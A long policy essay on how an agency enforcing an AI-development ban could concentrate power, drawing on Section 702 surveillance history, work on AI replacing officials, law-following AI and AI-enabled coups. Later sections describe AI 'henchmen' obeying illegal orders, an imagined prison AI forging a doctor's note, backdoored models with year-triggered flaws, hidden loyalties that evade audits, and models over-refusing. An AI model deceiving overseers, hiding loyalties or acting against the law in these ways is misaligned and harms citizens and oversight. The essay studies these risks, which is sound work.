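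The checks then worked fairly quickly. In January 2014 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reported that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference. In May 2015 an appeals court held that the programme was illegal, and in June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and required the government to request specific ones. The NSA gave up on the replacement system in early 2019 after technical problems, and its legal authority expired in 2020.

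So power can move back, even from an intelligence agency during a long campaign against terrorism. But bulk collection had lasted about fourteen years, it was exposed only because a man broke the law, and the programme proved nearly useless. Congress would find it harder to take back a power that worked. It would also be hard to judge AI enforcement by its results, since a government could credit its own vigilance for every year without a catastrophe.

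### Improper searches under Section 702

The 2008 law is the better test, because the agencies value it highly. Its Section 702 let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the FISA court approved the general procedures once a year. NSA reports based on Section 702 collection contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

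The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but it collects their messages whenever they communicate with a target. Agents can then search the collected data for an American's name, telephone number or email address without a warrant. *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reported, from a court opinion released that year, that the FBI logged nearly 300,000 abuses between 2020 and early 2021. Agents searched for the names of racial-justice protesters and donors to a political campaign, among others, according to *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) by the privacy group EPIC. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the FISA court called the problems "persistent and widespread" but approved the programme for another year because the FBI had changed its procedures.

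The number of searches has since fallen steeply. The table combines the board's figures for 2022 with those in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The FBI's reporting years run from December to November.

| Year | FBI search terms linked to Americans | Terms used by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | Estimated foreign targets |
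|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 349,823 |

The FBI had already changed its software so that searches no longer included Section 702 data by default. In April 2024 Congress also required agents to get approval before searching for an American, and required the Justice Department to audit each search. Over the following year the department found that 98.66 per cent of the FBI's searches followed the rules. At the 2025 volume, the remaining 1.34 per cent would be about 100 improper searches a year. This is a large improvement, and it happened without a warrant requirement. Some Justice Department officials now worry that agents are so afraid of making a mistake that they avoid searches they ought to run.

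The official numbers have weaknesses, though, because the audits cover only the searches that the FBI identifies as concerning Americans. According to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, the department learned in August 2024 that agents had been using a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted or tracked. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the tool more mildly, as a drop-down menu that let agents narrow a search they had already made. The FBI's searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and the published figures do not show why.

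The watchdog has become weaker too. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member and no quorum. Its staff therefore produced its 2026 report without a vote by a full board. The staff had access to classified material, and their figures agree with those of other official bodies, so there is no particular reason to reject the figures. But a president who can remove an oversight board's members can decide how much independent checking there will be.

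Section 702 also shows how a surveillance law grows. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that the law did not require a certain kind of company to hand over data. Congress responded in 2024 by extending the law to any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions such as homes and restaurants. This wider definition plausibly covers data centres. The Justice Department promised to use it only for the kind of company in the court case, and has told the board's staff that it is keeping the promise. A later administration could interpret the statute more broadly.

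The same act added international drug trafficking to the purposes of collection. The FISA court rejected the government's first application to collect for this purpose in February 2025 because the procedures did not protect Americans well enough, and approved a revised version in April. The court worked as a check, but it could only improve the terms of an expansion that Congress had already chosen. The government's estimated number of foreign targets rose by 30 per cent in two years.

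### The lapse of June 2026

Each time Congress renewed Section 702, it set an expiry date and generally added new restrictions. In 2026 the renewal failed. Democratic support collapsed after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). A secret FISA court opinion of 17 March had also described "serious abuses", according to a letter from Wyden (2026) to other senators. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, but the administration did not. The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and the law expired the next day.

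Collection has continued anyway, because existing orders remain valid until they expire. In March the FISA court reportedly approved another year, so the agencies can carry on until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need an individual order for each target under the 1978 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Supporters in both parties are trying to restore the law before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill.

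The courts may also limit surveillance. In February 2025, a federal district court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it was the first court to do so, and the case was on appeal as of March 2026. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had relied on the rules in good faith.

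The expiry date gave opponents a chance to stop the programme without passing a new law over a president's veto. An expiry date would be more dangerous in an AI ban, because developers might start forbidden training runs immediately if the enforcement law lapsed during a political quarrel. The transition rule, which keeps existing orders in force for some months, would reduce that risk but would also give the executive time to look for another legal basis.

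The comparison with Section 702 probably overstates the danger of AI enforcement in one respect. Under Section 702, the government holds the content of private conversations, whereas a chip register holds serial numbers and addresses. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that Section 702 would be a relatively poor tool for repressing dissent, because it forbids the government to target Americans or to collect messages it knows are entirely domestic. An AI enforcer would have no such restriction, because American companies and researchers would be among its main targets.

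### The garrison state

Political scientists have debated for decades whether a lasting external threat must make a free country authoritarian. In a 1941 article, "The Garrison State", Harold Lasswell imagined a world in which "specialists on violence" had become the most powerful group in society. Air power put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so he expected governments to organise all of society for defence. Rulers would need modern managerial and technical skills, and they would use propaganda to keep up morale. Elections and parliaments might survive only as ceremonies. Lasswell presented this outcome as possible but not inevitable.

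Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) explains why the United States did not become a garrison state, even though it faced a nuclear-armed rival for forty years. The Cold War created constant pressure for higher taxes, conscription and central planning. Friedberg argues that three things kept these in check: a constitution that divides power, interest groups that did not want to pay, and a widespread dislike of strong government. Congress repeatedly refused Truman's request for universal military training. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies rather than making them. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output during the Korean War to below 5 per cent by the late 1970s, and the draft ended in 1973. Friedberg adds that these limits helped America win the Cold War by keeping its economy healthier than the Soviet one.

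This is strong evidence against Lasswell's scenario, but it is mainly about money, manpower and industry. The telegram programme, the FBI's detention list and the president's sole control over nuclear war all date from the same decades. Friedberg's forces seem to work best against burdens that people notice. Americans could see a tax bill or a draft notice and complain to their representatives, but few knew that the CIA was opening letters.

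AI enforcement would put few such burdens on most people. It would need inspectors, analysts and police, but far fewer people than the millions of soldiers of the 1950s, and its cost would be a tiny share of the federal budget. AI companies would still resist the visible restrictions, because they would notice each new one and have the money to fight it. The hidden parts of enforcement, such as informants and combined customer records, would be more like the programmes that the forces Friedberg describes did not stop.

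### Evidence from other countries

The history of the United States alone can't show whether threats generally centralise power. Douglas Gibler tested the idea across countries in a 2010 article, "Outside-In". He separated threats to a state's own territory from other international disputes, because people fear losing their homeland more than they fear most quarrels over policy. Gibler argues that territorial threats lead opposition parties to support the leader and justify a large army, and that the leader then uses this support to reduce the number of veto players, meaning the institutions and parties whose consent a government needs to change policy. As he expected, he found weaker opposition and more centralised institutions in states under territorial threat.

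The study supports the general fear, but its implications for AI are uncertain. Voters might not rally behind a leader over a rogue training run as they would over an army on the border, because many of them doubt the danger. After years of warnings about AI, the American parties have not united behind anyone. If an AI system caused a disaster, or if China seemed about to build superintelligence, the reaction could be much closer to those in Gibler's cases. It is also unclear whether territorial disputes cause centralisation, since centralised governments may be more likely to get into them.

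Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied a situation closer to an enforcement emergency in "Autocratization by Decree" (2021). They compared sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The increase is relative, so if the normal risk were 2 per cent a year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 per cent, and most democracies would still avoid erosion in any given year. Some of the difference may reflect leaders who declared an emergency because they already wanted more power. The length of the emergency matters a great deal for an enforcer because the risk accumulates. At those illustrative rates, the chance of erosion would be about 10 per cent over three years and 51 per cent over twenty, compared with 6 and 33 per cent without an emergency.

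### Methods of control that return home

In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that when a government controls people abroad, it develops methods that it later uses on its own citizens. They call this the boomerang effect. Foreign operations face weaker legal limits, so officials can experiment. Some of these officials come home with new skills and a greater tolerance for coercion, and take jobs in domestic agencies or firms. The equipment used abroad also gets cheaper and becomes available to the police.

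Coyne and Hall's best early example is Ralph Van Deman, an army officer who helped run a surveillance system against Filipino resistance after the United States took the Philippines from Spain. In 1917 Van Deman set up the army's new intelligence section in Washington, which spied on Americans during the First World War. After retiring, he kept private files on suspected radicals in California. Coyne and Hall also trace police SWAT teams partly to Vietnam veterans, and describe how drones spread from foreign battlefields to American police departments.

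These cases show that the boomerang effect happens, but not how often. Coyne and Hall chose methods that were later used in the United States, and a fair test would also count those that were not. American police don't call in air strikes, and two decades of night raids by soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan did not make such raids by soldiers routine in the United States. Domestic causes also matter. Police departments wanted SWAT teams partly because of riots and armed robberies in the 1960s.

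Much of AI enforcement would happen at home from the beginning, because the draft treaty calls for registration, inspections and searches inside the enforcer's own territory. Coyne and Hall's argument that methods used abroad return home is more relevant to methods that the law would allow only abroad, such as sabotaging a data centre by cyberattack, breaking into a company's network to look for hidden training runs, or paying informants to report on researchers. An agency that had done this successfully in other countries for ten years would have the software and the staff to do it in California. Laws restricting the army and the CIA at home would be an obstacle, and they have kept most soldiers out of ordinary policing.

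These checks are less effective against information. Under Section 702, the NSA collects messages to learn about foreigners, and the FBI receives those relevant to its own national security investigations, which came from about 3 per cent of the targets in 2025. That data can affect an American without any officer returning from overseas, because an agent in a field office can search it just by typing in a name.

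## How AI staff could remove the need for officials' cooperation

American surveillance has always needed people to carry it out. CIA officers opened letters, telegraph company employees handed over telegrams, and FBI agents typed in names. Any of these people could have refused, stalled, resigned or gone to a newspaper, and a president planning something illegal had to consider that risk. If the enforcing state gave this work to AI, it would need far fewer people to agree.

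### What officials can refuse

In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's opponent in that year's election and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing with it. Walters locked it in a safe and later gave it to congressional investigators. The director of an AI enforcement agency could easily receive a similar list of companies to inspect.

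Officials may refuse to cooperate out of conscience or fear of punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials who wilfully violate someone's constitutional rights can go to prison. The next president's Justice Department may be glad to prosecute them. Officials can also expose acts they don't want to take part in. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars published by Lawfare, credits people inside the government with revealing the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

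The need for officials' cooperation often fails as a check on leaders. The CIA, for example, opened letters for twenty years without anyone stopping it. But the check gets stronger as a plan needs more people. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or leaking, the chance that at least one of 200 does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With ten participants, it is about 10 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another and a careful leader picks loyal ones. Still, a leader who needs ten people instead of 200 faces a much lower risk of refusal or leaks.

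### How an enforcement agency could do without them

An agency would probably start using AI because it had too much to read. Suppose that every frontier AI chip needed a new operating licence each month. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million of these chips, so at one minute per renewal, the agency would need about 2,100 full-time staff for renewals alone. It would also have power readings, customer records and intercepted messages to examine. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that AI lets 20 people in Project Maven, the Defense Department's programme for analysing video, do work that used to take 2,000.

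Next, the AI would move from sorting data to proposing actions. It might rank suspicious data centres, draft the warrant applications and recommend which licences to suspend. An official would still approve each step, but someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day and sees only the AI's summary of the evidence has little basis for rejecting any of them. Rozenshtein expects that legal requirements for human approval could turn into rubber-stamping.

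With AI staff, fewer people would know what the agency was doing. Today an order to investigate a company passes through supervisors, analysts, lawyers and technicians, who each learn something about it. A director could instead give the order to an AI system that the agency had designed to keep secrets. Lawfare warns that officials may choose AI for their most controversial work for this reason.

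Eventually the leader might not have to give an order. Rozenshtein describes training a model on a president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, then using it to screen memos and recommendations across the government. Staff would correct the model by occasionally showing the president a sample of its decisions. If an enforcement agency used such a model to choose its inspections, companies that the president had attacked in public might get more of them. Walters could refuse because somebody handed him a list, whereas this model would produce a ranking that nobody had explicitly requested.

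People would still have to enter warehouses and seize chips, but they might not know what they were taking part in. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a prison and punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine. The pharmacist obeys because the note looks genuine. The prisoner suffers permanent eye damage but can't sue the AI because it isn't a legal person, and may be unable to sue the state because of its immunity. An inspector could be deceived into carrying out an abusive order in the same way. If chips had a remote shutdown switch, the state could disable them without sending an inspector.

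### Presidential control and AI henchmen

Rozenshtein calls the result of this process the "unitary artificial executive". The name comes from the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Lawyers have mostly argued about whether presidents may dismiss officials at will. Rozenshtein, who used to work at the Justice Department, thinks the bigger obstacle has been practical, since one person can't supervise nearly three million employees, many of whom know how to ignore an instruction. An AI stand-in for the president could check these employees' decisions on subjects the president has never thought about.

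He names four other ways AI could strengthen presidents: more frequent emergencies, automatic enforcement of every rule, propaganda on a huge scale, and secret military systems that act too fast for oversight. Automatic enforcement is especially relevant to a ban on AI development. Legislators often set harsh penalties assuming that officials will overlook trivial violations. Under the draft treaty, a university department with seventeen unregistered H100s would be breaking the rules, but a human inspector might let it off with a warning. Software that enforced the rules in every case would make the law much harsher than legislators intended, and an executive that could switch the software off for its friends would gain considerable leverage.

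An obedient AI system might also break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that serve the person in charge loyally and treat the law only as a source of risk to that person. A henchman obeys the law only when getting caught would harm its boss more than the crime would benefit them. It would have no reason to testify in return for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory. It might also hide a crime from its boss, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

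AI companies don't set out to sell AI staff that would obey illegal orders, and several already instruct their models to follow the law. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a loyal AI system is not automatically law-abiding, and some customers would prefer one without scruples. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a later essay (O'Keefe 2026, under "Scalable Subordinates"), argues that one corrupt official can do only limited harm, but a single AI system might do the work of a whole department. Its design could then matter as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate has to confirm.

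### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is more worried about AI that nobody understands. In *The Double Black Box* (Deeks 2025), the outer box is the secrecy around national security, which keeps Congress, judges and the public from seeing what the executive does. The inner box is the AI itself, since even its programmers often can't explain why it made a recommendation.

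An agency that polices AI development would have good reasons to keep its detection methods secret, so that violators could not evade them, and to use the most capable models, which are hard to interpret. If it then suspended a company's licence, the company might not get to see the evidence, and the agency's own lawyers might not know why the model had flagged the company. Deeks's earlier Just Security essay, *The Double Black Box*, adds that it would be hard to decide who was at fault for a serious error.

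These two fears conflict somewhat, because a president can't have perfect control over a system whose reasoning is a mystery, and might get decisions that no president would have wanted. The company, though, can't find out whether the model was following the president's wishes or had made a mistake, so the distinction makes little difference to it.

### How far American agencies have gone

In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, published an inventory of 3,611 uses of AI in the government during 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69 per cent. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105 per cent because it uses a lower count for 2024. Some of the growth is due to better reporting.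 NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. About half of the listed uses were in operation or in a pilot.

Agencies classed 445 uses of AI as high-impact, meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. The Justice Department has 114 of these and the Department of Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required risk-management information. It also found 32 uses, nine of them Justice Department law enforcement tools, that agencies had treated as risky in 2024 but no longer classed as high-impact. Agencies usually gave the reason that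 AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which they could say about any system whose recommendations a person signed off on.

An agency in the US health department already uses AI tools to look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, has suggested using AI more widely to keep agencies in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent", FedScoop reported. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, argue that critics of the grant screening really object to the policy, since agencies are supposed to comply with executive orders. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the screening is illegitimate. But some employees reviewing the grants themselves would have interpreted a vague order narrowly, whereas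 software can apply a single interpretation to every grant.

The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which would do much of an AI enforcer's most sensitive work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts them from certifying that they use ordinary commercial AI. The military has adopted chatbots fast. Its platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million the following June (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). By September it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

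None of this proves that AI has replaced anyone who would have refused an order. Many of the uses are tasks such as translation, summaries and office work. However, Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress depends on such reports to oversee the department, and an official who writes one learns more about a programme than one who skims an AI draft.

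### The case for less friction

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, challenged Rozenshtein's argument in a conversation in December 2025 (Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Goldsmith said that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy, so he found it hard to see why anyone should call the result a dictatorship if the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein answered that people who like the current president should imagine the next one with the same power. He also thinks the president, Congress and the civil service together express what voters want better than the president alone does.

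Bureaucratic resistance can protect abuses as well as prevent them. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, and presidents hesitated to remove him. His independence did not protect Martin Luther King from FBI harassment. In an AI enforcement agency, inspectors might go easy on a company that could later hire them, or harass one that had embarrassed them. Software that applied the same published test to every company would be fairer, and Rozenshtein agrees that AI could make government faster and less biased.

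Goldsmith also doubted that AI could represent a president accurately. In September 2025 American forces struck a boat they suspected of smuggling drugs, then struck it again. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike, and Goldsmith questioned whether a model would have predicted that any better than the commanders did. Rozenshtein replied that AI only has to be better than the human alternative, and that it would be most useful for routine decisions that no political appointee examines. Goldsmith said he was very sceptical that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded that it might take a long time, but said the presidency is already so strong that even incremental gains in its power would be dramatic.

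AI models have improved a lot since that conversation, so the doubts about the technology are weaker now, but those about the government are still reasonable. Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known status had not got past the pilot stage, and that agencies were short of technical staff. An AI enforcer might do better, because it would probably have a large budget and an urgent mission.

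Another argument for AI is that it can keep a complete record. Officials can agree on something in a corridor and never write it down, whereas a computer can log every instruction it receives. Software can also enforce rules on officials, as the FBI's new default settings did for searches of Section 702 data. But a log is useful only if somebody outside the agency can read it and the agency can't edit it. The FBI also had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted.

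Congress and the courts could use AI too. Lawfare asks whether the government's AI systems could send updates to congressional committees, obey court orders automatically, or report abuses without waiting for a human whistleblower. In a binding regime, Congress could buy models as good as the executive's, but in an exempt-enforcer regime it would have to oversee the world's most capable AI with weaker models. In either regime, its models could analyse only the information the executive hands over.

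Forbidding the enforcer to use AI would have drawbacks too, because the agency might then miss the violations it was set up to find. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people may be unable to judge the behaviour of very capable AI systems without help from other AI.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only "law-following AI", which would serve its users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Earlier writers imagined programming a few legal rules into a machine one by one. Current models can read statutes and court decisions, so designers could train them to obey a much larger body of law, including the Constitution.

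The proposal relies mainly on requiring an agency to show that a model reached a minimum score on trial cases before giving the model a sensitive job. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer this to lawsuits after the harm, because the government and its officials are immune from many such suits. They also suggest that courts could set aside decisions made by lawless AI, and that the government could run its AI agents only on chips that check for a certificate.

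If an enforcement agency told a law-following AI system to suspend a company's licence because its chief executive had criticised the president, the system should refuse, since the suspension would be unlawful retaliation. But if the agency told it to inspect all of the company's sites this month and gave no reason, each inspection might be legal. O'Keefe accepts that every law has gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Broad laws are a bigger problem, because officials could abuse them without exploiting any gaps. If Congress let the enforcer stop any computing it considered dangerous, a perfectly law-abiding AI system would carry out most abusive orders.

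An AI system can also refuse when it shouldn't. The Defense Department made a similar complaint about Anthropic. An enforcer might face this problem during a real emergency if a system misclassified a legitimate order to disconnect a data centre as an illegal seizure. Lawyers and programmers would have to decide how certain the system must be before it refuses, and nobody has settled how to train a model to follow the law in general.

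### Who decides what is lawful

An AI system could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the system to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge or getting a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, particularly in national security.

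Within the executive branch, the president has the final say on what the law means, usually through the Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002, that office advised that interrogators could be very cruel without committing torture. Jack Goldsmith withdrew the opinion in 2004, after taking over the office. An AI system that accepted the office's advice as binding would have treated those methods as lawful for nearly two years. Congress could order government AI to ignore such opinions when they are clearly wrong, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether that would violate the president's constitutional authority.

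Letting judges make the final decision would concentrate power in the courts, since one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every AI system in the government overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. A more cautious design would have the AI stop whenever the law was in serious doubt and leave the task to people. That would restore the need for officials' cooperation where it matters most, if the agency still employed enough people to do the work.

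All of this assumes the executive can't retrain the system. An agency with its own copy of a model could train it further until it stopped refusing, and tests of the original version would then be worthless. It could also choose a model that anyone can download. Rozenshtein says that the Department of Government Efficiency, which led Trump's cuts to the federal workforce, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort employees' replies to an email, and that Meta could not have refused because the model was openly available. A model might also contain a hidden backdoor that makes it break the law in certain conditions.

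Contractors provide some protection for now. They helped develop 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses whose developers Brookings could identify. Their engineers might notice a suspicious request and object to it, although other companies have seen from the government's treatment of Anthropic that objecting can hurt them. A stronger protection would be for somebody outside the executive to test the version of the AI in actual use, and retest it after every significant change.

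### Asking Congress first

O'Keefe would give Congress the job of approving particular systems. Congress would pass a law listing "Protected Use Cases", the government functions most open to abuse, and forbid AI in them unless it gave permission. Likely candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of soldiers inside the country. The process would then have four steps:

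1. The executive develops and tests a system, which it may do without permission.
2. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the model, its safeguards and test results, who may use it, and for what.
3. Congress negotiates changes and votes on an ordinary law that permits that system alone.
4. Congress monitors how the executive uses it. The permission can expire, and it can allow security fixes while forbidding new uses.

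Congress might allow an AI enforcement agency to use a system that looks for illegal training in data from registered data centres, but forbid the agency to connect the system to tax records or let it recommend prosecutions. Congress could also require a new vote before anyone retrained the model, which would partly solve the problem of the executive removing the safeguards.

The best feature of O'Keefe's proposed law is that it would keep AI out of the protected functions when Congress can't agree, so a president who wanted it there would have to win a vote. At present, deadlock generally leaves the executive free to use whatever AI it likes. The law would be difficult to pass because the president could veto it, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine Congress overriding a veto of limits on presidential power.

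O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical knowledge, and suggests giving it a research office with separate staff for each party. Expertise would help less if the majority wanted what the president wanted, as members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy often did. Delay is another problem, since people who hide training runs would change their methods faster than Congress could approve new software to catch them. An agency could also abuse the exception for testing by calling a system a pilot while using it on real companies, so the law would have to limit how many people a test could affect.

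Enforcing the ban may be the hardest part. O'Keefe proposes punishing officials who knowingly break it, as the Antideficiency Act punishes officials who spend money Congress has not approved. But the Justice Department is not known to have prosecuted anyone under that act, and the department's prosecutors work for the president, who can also pardon offenders.

Congress could give companies and individuals a right to overturn any decision that came from an unapproved system, but they would first have to find out that AI was involved. Since 2016, the French government has had to tell people when an algorithm has automated an administrative decision about them, and they can appeal to a human reviewer, according to Sanders and Schneier. An American version would also have to cover secret systems, perhaps by notifying a judge instead of the company.

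## How a coup could arise inside the enforcing state

A president with obedient AI staff could misuse a government without abolishing elections. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the worse possibility that somebody could use AI to seize the state outright, even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try. An enforcing state would restrain private AI projects but give its own head of state and armed forces new powers over everybody's computing.

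Their argument is about AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. Such AI would beat the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design, and it could control robots that replace soldiers. If it ran as efficiently as a human brain, an AI company could probably afford millions or billions of copies by 2030. Whoever staged a coup in the country with the best AI might then be able to dominate the rest of the world. A coup in the enforcing state would put the new ruler in an especially strong position to do so, because they would inherit a register of the world's chips and the forces that sabotage foreign data centres.

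### Loyal systems and hidden loyalties

Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI systems that replaced soldiers might obey one leader instead, even if nobody was planning a coup. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both him and the law but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

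An enforcer would face this kind of pressure for as long as the ban lasted. It would want to be able to disable a forbidden data centre at short notice, and its leaders could argue that every month of legal testing gave violators more time. They would also have a respectable reason to want systems that always carry out orders immediately.

A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against. This is when somebody deliberately trains an AI system to serve a particular person's interests without its users knowing. Forethought considers executives at AI companies best placed to do this, though a government official or a foreign spy could too. That system could then help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, and a later version could end up in the army.

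A disloyal AI system could harm an enforcement agency even if it controlled no weapons. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warn that such a system could be "blind" to intelligence that incriminates the person it favours. If the agency used it to review intercepted messages and electricity records, it could overlook a data centre linked to that person.

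Researchers have already made crude versions. In a 2024 experiment described by Dillingham and colleagues, models wrote normal code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour taught the models to hide it. In another test, teams of auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for practising such audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and doesn't disclose it when asked.

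These experiments show that hidden loyalties are possible, but they are not evidence that any government or company has used one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, describes the nearest thing to a real case, in which a frontier model in public use systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior was obvious enough for outsiders to notice, but they might miss a loyalty designed to survive an audit.

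### How exemptions affect exclusive access

A group with far better AI than everyone else could attempt a coup without loyal robots or hidden loyalties. It could use the AI to outmanoeuvre opponents, find gaps in the constitution, break into military networks or develop weapons without employing anyone who might talk. Forethought points out that this would be much harder if everyone had similar AI, because people could keep one another in check. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse, since auditors with weak AI would struggle to find a loyalty that someone had used strong AI to hide.

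The likelihood of exclusive access depends mainly on whether the limits apply to the enforcer. If they do, and the regime works, nobody has superhuman AI, and the president's staff, the opposition, the courts and the newspapers can all buy models of about the same quality. The executive could still gain power from surveillance and licensing, but its opponents would have models about as good as its own.

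In an exempt-enforcer regime, enforcement produces exclusive access. The leader in an ordinary race has competitors a few months behind, but an exempt enforcer would shut them down, abroad by force if necessary. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP while everyone else has to stay below the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the others would need 6.3 years to match that model, and the ban on research is meant to prevent even that progress.

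Forethought lists several reasons why a single national AI project would raise the risk of a coup, which apply more strongly to an exempt project. Nobody outside the project would understand its technology well enough to check it for hidden loyalties. If the project's own AI did the checking, that AI might be disloyal too. No rival system could monitor the project's AI in sensitive jobs. Without competitors for customers, the project would have little reason to share its best models. The government and the army would both depend on the project, so one flaw could compromise both.

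Centralising AI development in one project could slow the race, allow more safety work and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. Forethought accepts these benefits but recommends against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. An enforcer could exempt several domestic companies instead of one project, which would preserve some rivalry, but the same executive would decide which companies kept their exemptions.

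A project that several states share falls between these cases. A partner's consent checks the host government only as long as the host can't carry on alone. One precedent Forethought mentions is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But the bombs and most of the factories were in America. Congress cut Britain off from most nuclear information in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

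Sharing superhuman AI between governments could also leave each country's citizens unprotected from their own leader. If an American president and a Chinese leader both had it, each could stop the other from dominating the world, but neither would have much reason to protect the other country's legislature or courts. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that rebel leaders and their commanders can share power credibly after winning a war because they have relied on each other through long fighting. Rival governments that had joined a project out of fear would have no such history.

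### If the monitors run a secret project

The weak point of a binding regime is a secret project. Forethought warns that if nobody is supposed to have a dangerous capability, nobody must be able to get around the restrictions, or a single actor might end up with it. The agency that hunts for secret AI projects would be very well placed to run one. It might hold confiscated chips, and it would know what investigators look for and where they don't look. It would also have lists of the researchers it needed, many of whom the ban would have put out of work.

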